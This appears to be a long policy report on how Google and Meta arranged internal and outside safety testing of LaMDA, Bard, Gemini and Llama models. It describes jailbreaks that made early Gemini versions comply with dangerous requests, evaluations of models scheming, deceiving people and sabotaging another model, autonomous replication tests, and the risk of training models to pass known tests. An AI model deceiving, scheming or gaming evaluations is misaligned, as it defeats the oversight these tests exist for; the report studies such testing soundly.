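In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let outsiders try LaMDA. Thousands of employees had already tested the model, and Quartz reported that the next users would be invited academics, researchers and policymakers. In August Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States who had asked for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

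The app offered three demonstrations:

- **Imagine It:** the user named a place, and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it in the imagination.
- **List It:** the user gave a goal, and LaMDA broke it down into smaller tasks.
- **Talk About It (Dogs Edition):** LaMDA held a conversation about dogs and tried to stay on the subject.

Before the launch, Google had "product experts" attack the model, but it did not say whether they worked for the company. The experts found further harmful answers, including stereotypes based on gender and culture, and Google added filters that blocked certain words and phrases. Users could rate a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use the ratings to improve its products. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews.

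The invited users were closer to trusted testers than to a red team. Their ratings could reveal an offensive remark in a conversation about dogs, but the app was designed to stay on that subject, so it could show them little about how LaMDA handled questions about toxins. Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI, argued that people could get only "a skewed understanding of how the system works" because Google decided which prompts they could use. The restrictions made sense for protecting casual users, but Google could have given a few researchers a less restricted version.

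### What Google measured in PaLM

PaLM, which Google described in April 2022, was a general language model with 540 billion parameters, not a chatbot. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) credits the work to many teams at Google Research and across Alphabet, and mentions no outside testers.

Most of the published results are about ability. PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks, such as answering questions and completing sentences. Across 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 tests, it did better than two other models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and better than the average person. It solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with a previous best of 55%, and could repair faulty computer programs.

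The PaLM paper also reported tests for bias and other risks. It included a datasheet on the training data and a model card, which sets out a model's intended uses and test results. Narang and Chowdhery wrote that these analyses outlined only some of the risks, and that anyone using PaLM for a particular purpose would need to study that use separately.

Google did not release PaLM with the paper. Other researchers could read the scores and run the public tests on their own models, but they could not repeat the tests on PaLM or try attacks that Google had not thought of. This made it harder to judge PaLM's safety than its ability, because a clean result on a bias test may only mean that the test was too narrow.

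### Whether a withheld model needs outside testers

Google arguably didn't need outside testers while it hadn't released its models. An unreleased chatbot can't give the public dangerous advice, and the company can spend its effort on improving the model. Microsoft's experience somewhat supports Google's caution. In February 2023, soon after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Microsoft had to limit it because users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers.

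Outside testing is less urgent for a withheld model than for one about to launch, but it is still needed, because the decision to withhold depends on somebody's judgement of the model, and nobody outside Google could check that judgement. The reviewers may have been too strict, as De Freitas and Shazeer evidently thought. Or they may have been right to hold LaMDA back but mistaken about its main faults, in which case Google would have spent two years fixing the less important ones.

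The argument is weakest as a reason to refuse researchers access. If Google doubted that the chatbot was safe, outside experts could have helped assess its dangers, and letting a few of them test it under confidentiality agreements would have posed little risk to the public. OpenAI had earlier shared GPT-2 with researchers while initially keeping it from the public. By 2022 Google seemed to accept part of this reasoning, writing in its account of Imagen that it was looking for a way to balance "the value of external auditing" against the risks of unrestricted access.

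A company may also withhold a model only temporarily. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, and said it hoped to release the chatbot widely within weeks. If outside researchers had started testing LaMDA in 2020 or 2021, they would have had years to find its rarer faults before Bard's release.

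## How Google tested Bard before its 2023 launch

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to the public on 21 March. By then about 80,000 employees and 10,000 invited outsiders had tried it, whereas GPT-4 had a little over 50 outside testers. But Google mainly wanted the outsiders' opinions of the product, and relied on its own staff to attack Bard and judge whether it was ready.

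### From announcement to public access

Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that this version needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. He said that trusted testers would get Bard straight away and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". Google had therefore announced an approximate launch date before the external testers had tested it.

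Two days later, Reuters reported that Bard had made a mistake in its own advertisement, crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%. *A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the mistake showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which the company was "kicking off this week" with its trusted testers.

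At a company meeting in early March, an employee called Bard's demonstration demoralising. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it (Fortune, 2023). Less than three weeks later, Google opened a waiting list to people in the United States and Britain. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called the chatbot an "early experiment" and said the next critical step was getting feedback from more people. Google had limited the length of conversations, and a pop-up warned users that Bard would not always be right.

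### What Google asked its testers to do

The figures of 80,000 and 10,000 come from a memo Pichai sent to staff on launch day. Prakash (2023) relays CNBC's account of the memo in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. Pichai wrote that the trusted testers came from "a variety of backgrounds and perspectives" and warned that "things will go wrong".

In February, Pichai asked employees to "pressure test Bard" for two to four hours each, according to CMSWire. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, asked them to correct Bard's answers on subjects they understood well. 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* describes the instructions. Employees were to write in a polite, neutral tone and avoid suggesting that Bard had emotions. If Bard gave medical, legal or financial advice, or said something hateful,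 they were to give the answer a thumbs-down and not rewrite it.

Much of this was closer to training than testing, since the employees were writing examples for Bard to learn from. Raghavan also hoped their use would show how much traffic the system could handle. The rule about sensitive subjects was sensible, because an employee's amateur medical advice could have made Bard worse, but it meant Google needed other people to test how dangerous Bard's answers on those subjects were.

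According to Google's July 2023 post *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, hundreds of employees with varied backgrounds volunteered for internal red teaming before Bard's release, deliberately trying to break its content policies.

### The trusted testers compared with GPT-4's experts

The trusted testers did come from outside Google. A spokesperson described them as a geographically diverse group who would help the company understand how regular users would encounter Bard, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023). The five questions show how far this was from the testing of GPT-4:

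| Question | Bard's trusted testers | GPT-4's outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | About 10,000 people chosen by Google, which did not name them in its announcements | More than 50 specialists, 41 of whom OpenAI named |
| What access? | An early version of the product | Several versions, including one with few safeguards |
| When? | From the week of 6 February, about six weeks before public access | From August 2022, up to seven months before release |
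| Which harms? | No published list; Google wanted to learn about ordinary use | Weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and others |
| What could findings change? | Google promised improvements but did not link any particular change to them | OpenAI described changes to what the model refused |

A pool of 10,000 people is useful for finding rare faults. If each of them had ten conversations with Bard, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations would turn up about ten times, while 50 people using the chatbot in the same way would probably miss it. LaMDA's developers had wanted a larger and more diverse group of testers for this reason. But even 10,000 ordinary users may never find a fault that appears only when someone disguises a request for a nerve agent as a school project.

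There is no sign that the trusted testers were independent evaluators. Some may have been experts who attacked Bard on their own initiative, but Google's announcements don't give enough detail to tell.

### The risk evaluation of Bard

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reproduces an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. When employees tried Bard shortly before the launch, one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard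 contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

These warnings are good evidence that Bard could give dangerous advice, but weaker evidence about how often it did, and they don't show whether ChatGPT was any better. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

Jen Gennai led the responsible innovation group, which applied Google's AI Principles. ChatGPT's success had led senior managers to declare a "code red", and in December 2022 Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness.

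In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. She said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

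The New York Times published a second account that month, reproduced by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and listed additional risks. She also said reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment.

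Outsiders haven't seen the evaluation, so they can't tell whether Gennai's changes made it more or less alarming. Sending a difficult case to executives was normal at Google, and managers may sometimes be right to overrule reviewers. But it matters whether these executives knew that two reviewers had recommended stopping the launch. If they read the recommendation and rejected it, they took the risk knowingly, but if Gennai had removed it, they may have approved the launch without learning of the reviewers' objection.

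Gennai's explanation also suggests that calling Bard an experiment weakened the review. Reviewers could list risks and propose precautions, but could not give a verdict on a product that Google was about to offer to the public. They may still have affected the terms of the launch, since Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, but there is no sign that they delayed it. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had told executives that releasing AI was "the company priority".

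### Whether outsiders would have had more power

Outside testers would probably not have had more power to stop the launch, since even ARC had no publicly known power to stop GPT-4's.

Outsiders could, however, have had more power to inform the public. The Google reviewers' objections became public only through leaks, more than two weeks after the launch. An outside group with a right to publish could have reported the same conclusion openly, and perhaps earlier. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed its safety staff not to get in the way of new AI tools. Outside testers could have been more candid because they wouldn't have depended on Google for their jobs. But they would still have needed Google's permission to test Bard, and a right to publish is most useful if the developer grants it before anyone knows the results.

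Google already consulted a standing group of outside experts, the Equitable AI Research Roundtable. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart et al., 2023), written by Google researchers and members of the group, describes how it works. The group has met since 2019. Its members are specialists in fields such as education, law and criminal justice from universities and non-profits, and Google pays them for their time. A product team shows them real examples of how its system behaves, including failures it has already found, and asks which harms matter most. The team may then use the discussion to write adversarial test sets, collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

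In one case, Google teams wanted the experts to approve methods of estimating people's demographic groups, so that the teams could check whether products worked equally well for everyone. The experts raised the more basic problem that many people might not trust a large technology company to hold such data, given how others had misused it in the past. A red team attacking a finished product might never have considered this.

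Smith-Loud and colleagues write that the Roundtable's organisers did not intend it to have a veto, and that it was not a formal part of Google's AI governance, although some product teams were referred to it through the governance process. In the sessions they describe, members discussed what a team had chosen to present and did not test the system themselves. Google said in July 2023 that the group was focusing on generative AI, but it is unclear whether the group discussed Bard before the launch.

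### What Google said about adversarial testing

After Bard's launch, Google gave more detail about its own tests. In its July post, it wrote that testers had found answers that made Bard seem like a person, so it restricted Bard's use of statements beginning with "I". Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* added that the company's AI Principles team had assessed Bard's risks, and that the team's recommendations led to more employee trials and adversarial testing before the first rollout. This is presumably the evaluation that Bloomberg and the Times reported on, but Google did not mention the disagreement over it.

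The update also describes a structured evaluation that three internal teams ran on Bard before launches. They wrote large sets of hostile questions and questions on sensitive subjects, and measured how often Bard gave an unsafe answer. One of the teams checked whether the rates met Google's goals for a launch.

Google published neither the rates nor the goals in the update, saying that information about its safety strategy was highly confidential and could put users at risk. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details of a filter secret, but a weak one for withholding a failure rate, which would help an attacker little. OpenAI had published several such figures for GPT-4. The goals matter too, because a test does little to restrain a company if its managers can lower the pass mark, as Gennai had suggested doing for fairness tests.

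In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, published in November 2023, Meier-Hellstern acknowledged that Google's early safety evaluations had relied entirely on human raters, who were slow and inconsistent because the company lacked standard definitions of safety. Google then wrote clearer guidelines and had language models score many of the answers and people score the difficult ones. It also used language models to write hostile prompts that covered a wider range of cultures and regions. Meier-Hellstern did not date these changes, so they may have come too late for Bard's launch.

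Meier-Hellstern named the Roundtable and Adversarial Nibbler as sources of outside ideas. Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to find prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures, so its entrants were not testing Bard.

Google also has an AI Red Team, which it introduced in a separate post in July 2023. Its members are in-house hackers who imitate attackers ranging from governments to malicious insiders. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) covers six kinds of attack, including extracting a model's training data and "poisoning" that data to change how the model behaves. The team looks for abuse as well as security faults, but most of these attacks are ways to compromise Google's system. The experts who tested GPT-4 spent much of their time on whether the model could help someone harm other people.

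Google lists security red teaming among its tests of "Bard and its updates". It says this testing uses its Secure AI Framework, which it introduced in June 2023, three months after Bard's launch, so the list may describe later versions better than the launch version. None of these accounts of Bard's testing describes a dangerous-capability evaluation. At the end of 2023, Google wrote that it had "begun to look ahead" to assessing what large models could do in cyberattacks.

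### PaLM 2

On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after opening Bard to the public, Google announced a new language model, PaLM 2, and began using it in Bard. The people who tested Bard before the launch had used a version of LaMDA. Their results could show whether Bard's filters and warnings worked, but were little help in predicting how PaLM 2 would behave.

*Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) mostly described what the model could do. Google had trained it on text in more than 100 languages, and it could pass advanced language exams and write computer code. Ghahramani did not explain who had tested the model's safety or how, though he promised that Gemini, which was still in training, would be "rigorously tested for safety".

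On a product page, Google described all versions of PaLM 2 as "evaluated rigorously for potential harms and biases", without naming the evaluators. It later said its technical report on the model included information from internal evaluation documents. These statements suggest that Google tested PaLM 2 for safety, but not whether outsiders took part. The only outside users Ghahramani mentioned were customers. A small group of developers had been trying the programming interface since March, and Google planned to give some cloud customers a medical version, Med-PaLM 2, that summer and ask for feedback on safe and helpful ways to use it.

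## How outside groups tested Gemini

Gemini appears to be the first language model that Google gave to independent groups for safety testing. Google has described such tests only for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the three original sizes, which was released in February 2024. By then the public had been using the smaller Gemini Pro in Bard for two months.

### The argument for outside evaluation

In April 2023 Google merged two AI laboratories, DeepMind and the Brain team of Google Research, to form Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini with other Google teams. A month later, Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on extreme risks. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one came from ARC. The paper shows what some Google researchers were recommending while Gemini was still in training, though it was not company policy.

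"Model evaluation for extreme risks" called on developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it had any tendency to do so. It said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for a catastrophe, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own.

The paper proposed two roles for outsiders alongside the developer's own tests. Outside researchers would get access to the model, probably through an API, to explore it or test particular properties. Auditors would help judge whether the developer could safely release the model.

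Shevlane and colleagues also considered how a company might undermine such tests. They suggested that industry standards or laws could set a minimum period for outsiders' access, so that a developer couldn't rush them. They said developers should avoid firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates, since a bad result might require a delay. Evaluators, they added, should consider keeping some tests private, because a company could train its model to pass the ones it knew about. They compared such training to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

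One practical obstacle was that few organisations could do the work, and the paper calls the system of outside evaluators "under-developed". It gives ARC's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as an example of outside testing. Its example from Google DeepMind was an internal project that included Make-me-say, a game in which a language model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

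### What Google disclosed in December 2023

On 6 December 2023, Google's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind announced the new models in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). They said that Bard would start using Gemini Pro that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and that developers would get Pro a week later. Gemini Ultra would not be released until early 2024, because Google was still completing its safety checks, including "red-teaming by trusted external parties".

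Google published the first edition of its technical report, *Gemini*, on the same day, with one short paragraph on external evaluation. Partners outside Google were using structured evaluations and red teaming to look for blind spots in the company's own tests. They covered a range of issues, including those in the voluntary commitments that Google and other AI companies had made at the White House in July. The partners designed their own tests and periodically reported the results to Google DeepMind.

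The paragraph leaves out how many partners there were, when they started testing and which of the three model sizes they tested. Google promised to add more detail to the report before making Ultra generally available.

### Whether outsiders tested Gemini Pro

There is no clear public evidence that an independent group tested Gemini Pro before its release. The best sign that one might have done so is that the two December documents describe outsiders stress-testing Google's "models", in the plural. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Weidinger, Barnhart et al., 2024), describes preparations for the first Gemini release and mentions that "independent external partners" evaluated Gemini, but it doesn't specify which size of the model they evaluated or when.

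However, the most detailed account of Pro's testing mentions no outsiders except users who took part in "trusted testing" of experimental releases. This account is a system card for the December version of Bard, which Google included in its 2023 progress update, and it describes tests by three internal teams. Google later gave a full account of its independent testers, which described their work on Ultra but not on Pro.

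The same progress update mentions a red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where more than 2,000 people tested language models from leading developers. Google supplied a model but did not identify it, and the event took place in August, four months before Gemini's release.

Therefore, independent groups probably did not test Pro in any depth before 6 December. This probably made little difference to the risk of a catastrophe. Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was close to GPT-3.5's 70% and well below GPT-4's 86.4%. Anyone who wanted an AI model's help with a weapon could already have tried GPT-4, which had been public for almost nine months.

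But the comparison is little help in judging everyday harms. A weaker model with poor safeguards may give dangerous medical advice that a stronger one would refuse to give, and Bard was about to offer Pro in most countries. The public had to rely on Google's own tests for those harms.

### How independent groups tested Gemini Ultra

Google published a longer edition of *Gemini* (2023) in 2024, after it had renamed Bard "Gemini". It explains that Google began working with "a small set of independent external groups" in 2023 and chose them for their expertise. They covered four areas:

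- **Autonomous replication:** the danger that ARC had looked for in GPT-4.
- **Weapons:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- **Cybersecurity:** including whether the model could help with attacks.
- **Societal risks:** such as unfair treatment of particular groups, political bias and false statements.

The groups had black-box access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra for "a number of weeks". Some typed questions into a chat window. Others used a programming interface, which let them send large batches of prompts and score the answers. They could adjust a few settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of the answers. Google did not give them the weights, the base model or the pre-training data.

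The checkpoint already had safety training, and filters blocked some content by default. Testers who used the API could turn some filters down or off, but Google wanted most testing done with the filters on because it was interested in the ordinary user's experience.

That is a reasonable aim, but the results show less about what the model could do than tests of a version with few safeguards, such as GPT-4-early. This matters because people often get around safeguards. In Google's own red teaming, simple jailbreaks got early versions of Gemini to comply with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google says it used this finding to fix the problem in later versions.

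Google told each group what to test, and each group chose its own methods, wrote its own prompts and produced its own report. Google's experts were available for advice. The groups had much more independence than Anthropic's crowdworkers or Bard's trusted testers. It is unclear whether the groups could publish their reports, as ARC published its conclusions about GPT-4 and Claude.

### When the tests took place

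Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024 through its paid service Gemini Advanced. The checkpoint dated from December, so the groups had at most ten weeks with it before the release, far less than GPT-4's earliest testers could have had. They may also have tested earlier checkpoints, since the first edition of the report, published on 6 December, already described outside tests.

Ten weeks is long enough for findings to affect a model's safety training. Google had also said only that it would release Ultra "early next year", so it had more time to respond to a bad result than it had with Bard.

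The independent groups tested a different version of Ultra from the one subscribers got. In December, Google was still refining Ultra with further training. It also made two versions of each chat model, one for developers and one for its own apps. The groups tested the developer version, while Gemini Advanced used the app version. The two versions shared a base model but had separate post-training, so tests of Ultra's chemistry knowledge should apply to both, but tests of how often it refused dangerous requests might not.

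### What Google did with the results

Google's internal teams and the bodies that oversee its models received the independent groups' findings. These bodies probably included Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff that reviews the lab's work for ethics and safety. Google did not name the groups, publish their findings on Ultra, or link any change in the model to their work. OpenAI had been more open about GPT-4 on all three points.

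Weidinger and colleagues wrote that outside testing had produced "meaningful insights that would have been difficult to obtain" in other ways, but gave no examples. They said the testing required Google to provide computing power and engineers' time, find secure ways to give outsiders access, and share information about a model before its release.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that publishing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations could draw attention to new ways of causing harm. But this doesn't explain why Google published nothing at all from the independent groups, because it did summarise its own tests in the same areas:

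- **Cyberattacks:** Ultra solved various entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning.
- **Persuasion and deception:** in conversations with volunteers, the models sometimes managed to deceive or influence people, with mixed results overall.
- **Self-proliferation:** programs built on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding at most tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves.
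- **Weapons:** experts judged the models' answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google graded answers to more than 360 questions about hazardous chemicals. It concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

Google could have described the independent groups' results at the same level of detail without helping an attacker. Readers could then have seen whether the groups agreed with the company.

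Google calls some of its internal tests "assurance evaluations". A group outside the model's development team runs them, usually at the end of a training run or before a decision about release. The group keeps its questions secret from the developers and gives them only general feedback, so that they can't train the model to pass, a problem that Shevlane and colleagues compared to the Volkswagen scandal. These precautions may have made the tests more reliable than hurried outside ones, though they are still internal.

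### Other outsiders who tried Gemini Advanced

Google's report also lists three kinds of external testing for Gemini Advanced, the finished product. Google collected feedback from 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", and interviewed some of them at length. A vendor recruited 50 power users to test the product across a range of areas. A partner agency supplied testers with security backgrounds, who attempted jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs designed to make a model do something unauthorised) and looked for weaknesses in the user interface.

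The security testers were a red team in the ordinary sense, but as hired contractors they were less independent than the groups that tested Ultra. The 170 power users were more like Bard's trusted testers. Google wanted the 120 users' opinions on safety, as well as on the product's personality, coding ability and accuracy.

Employees did far more of the testing on Gemini Advanced. Google trained 164 testers from 65 offices in 24 countries, and they submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations. Tens of thousands of other employees tried it in the first 14 hours of an internal trial.

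### Gemini 1.5 and 2.5

Google continued to use independent groups and gradually disclosed more about them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it gave them a checkpoint from February 2024, again for several weeks. Its report on that model adds that it paid the testers, some of whom worked full-time and others one to three days a week. The groups regularly presented their work to Google's teams and received feedback on what to do next. This probably made the tests more useful to Google, but it also gave the company some influence over their direction.

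*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the fullest account. Google's External Safety Testing Program focuses on the most capable models and those with the largest jumps in ability, so outsiders tested 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but none of the smaller, faster Flash models. If Google already followed this rule in 2023, that would explain why the groups tested Ultra and apparently not Pro.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
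|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | December 2023 checkpoint | February 2024 checkpoint | Preview 05-06, from May 2025 |
| Safety filters | Some testers could turn some off | Testers could turn them down or off | Testers could turn them down or off |
| Type of group | Independent groups of experts | Academic, civil society and commercial | Civil society and commercial |
| Pay | Not disclosed | Paid | Paid |
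| Results published | None from the independent groups | Some | Summaries for most areas |

In the chemical and biological test of 2.5 Pro, experts in subjects such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a particular mission. They used the model to help write a plan that fit the scenario's time and resource limits, and the plan was graded on its science and logistics. The model often gave accurate information about experiments, but its steps were too general for an attacker to carry out the plan. Writing a plan is a more realistic test than asking a list of separate questions, because a real attacker would have to combine many pieces of advice into a plan that worked.

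Another group tested whether 2.5 Pro would secretly pursue goals its users had not given it, using tasks that the model could complete only by deceiving someone, scheming or sabotaging another model. The group found 2.5 Pro about as capable of scheming as other models and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that way. Cybersecurity testers built simulated company networks with realistic weaknesses and found that 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's own specialists reached a similar conclusion.

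The most useful outside work may have been on radicalisation and harms to democracy, because Google had no comparable internal tests. The company passed the findings to the relevant teams but did not publish them. In cybersecurity, the outside groups mostly confirmed what Google already knew.

The groups gave Google their analyses, prompts and the model's answers, and Google's own experts rated the severity of each problem. They also judged whether the model had reached any of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which the company thinks a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had reached none of them. However, the model's hacking ability had increased enough for Google to plan more frequent testing and speed up its work on safeguards.

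### The dispute over late safety reports

In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising the US government and a summit in Seoul that it would be open about its models' risks. A spokesperson replied that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release, and that the documents would follow. Google had first given this answer on 2 April.

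Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. It said Google would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after making the family generally available. An expert on AI governance called the card "meager", according to a second article in Fortune. He worried that under this policy Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for purposes such as coding, though such versions can behave quite differently from the original. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

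Like the report, the outside tests seem to have been late, though a late report alone wouldn't show this. The spokesperson mentioned only internal evaluations. The independent groups tested Preview 05-06, whose label suggests a date of 6 May, at least a month after people could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not test the final version. Google says it focused them on an early version to get their findings sooner.

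The groups could therefore help improve the model before its general release, but they probably couldn't have warned against the first public release. Google called that release a "preview", which allowed it to offer the model to the public before completing all the steps it associates with a launch. The word "experiment" had much the same effect for Bard in 2023.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google now tests its models under its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. In the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", wording similar to the promise of testing "in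 appropriate cases" in its 2018 AI Principles. Unless a law requires outside parties, Google decides when involving them is appropriate.

Google has continued to draw complaints for its reluctance to name its testers. After the release of Gemini 3, a commenter on the newsletter thezvi argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts of Google's account on launch day, even if their full reports took longer. Some groups may want to stay anonymous, for example because they work on weapons, but that would not explain why Google names none of them.

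Google unveiled Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September 2026. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that it went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. About two weeks later, Google explained its precautions in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external safety testing and another on such testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while the first Gemini report covered outside testing in a single paragraph.

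On 28 October, Google introduced Carbon, a stronger model that *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as especially good at cybersecurity and long tasks. It went first to people who defend computer systems, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). These defenders are closer to trusted testers than to independent evaluators, though they have the expertise to notice if a model is dangerously good at hacking.

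## How Meta tested Llama 2 before releasing it

Before Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, more than 350 people tried to make it misbehave, roughly seven times as many as OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4. But Meta did not disclose how many of Llama 2's testers were its own employees, and it named no independent organisation that took part.

### Meta's earlier models

Meta's previous language models were mainly research projects, and Meta tested them mostly with public benchmarks. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, May 2022) described a family of models that Meta had built to match GPT-3. The researchers measured how well the models recognised hate speech, whether they preferred stereotyped sentences, how often they continued a prompt with toxic text, and how safely they replied in conversation. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or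 Google's PaLM.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that hostile prompts were "trivial to find" and that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". They had not tried to reduce the toxicity, because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. Meta therefore gave the largest model's weights only to researchers who asked for them, under a non-commercial licence. The paper thanks two Stanford researchers, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, for discussions about responsible release, but it does not describe any testing by outsiders. Zhang and colleagues expected outsiders to study the model after its release. They argued that the research community as a whole should define harms such as bias and toxicity, and that it needed access to models to do so.

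In August 2022, Meta released the weights of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT. It also put the chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people rated it above earlier public chatbots, and that its training included tasks designed to make conversations safer. The researchers wanted to learn from the public because conversations with paid crowdworkers were expensive to collect and might not reflect what ordinary users wanted. They also expected some users to be hostile, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had been in 2016, and developed training methods to cope with misleading feedback. The website's visitors were external testers in a loose sense, but they tested the chatbot after its release.

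In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Its developers reported benchmark results for stereotypes, toxic language and misinformation. Users nevertheless showed that Galactica could write convincing but false scientific text, and Meta took down the public demonstration within three days.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023. *LLaMA* (2023) reports four automatic tests of the largest version, which had 65 billion parameters:

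- **Toxic language:** the model completed about 100,000 prompts, and software scored each answer from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). The average was 0.128 on ordinary prompts, and it rose to 0.141 on prompts that asked for a polite and respectful answer.
- **Stereotypes:** the model was slightly less biased than GPT-3 on average, but more biased about religion, gender and age.
- **Gender and occupation:** the model made more mistakes when a sentence went against a stereotype, for example when "his" referred to a nurse.
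- **Truthfulness:** 57% of its answers to a set of misleading questions were true, compared with 28% for GPT-3.

The researchers acknowledged that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks", and they did not report any red teaming.

Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, but within days somebody had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. On 6 June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed this risk. They accepted that open models could help researchers find and fix faults, but thought Meta should have expected the leak. They also complained that it had given only "sparse details about its testing", far fewer than OpenAI had given about GPT-4.

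The senators compared LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was somewhat unfair because LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse such requests, but it was reasonable to ask why Meta had distributed a model without that training. In their letter, the senators also asked whom Meta had consulted inside and outside the company, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it could publish something like OpenAI's system card.

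Llama 2 came out six weeks after the letter. Meta had been training it since January, so the letter can't have prompted most of the work. The release was still a large change from LLaMA's. Meta released chat models as well as base models, allowed commercial use, and published a long paper with a section on red teaming.

### Who tested Llama 2

According to Touvron and colleagues, the red teams consisted of over 350 "internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors". They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation on social media, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning and creative writing, as well as people from a range of social and ethnic backgrounds.

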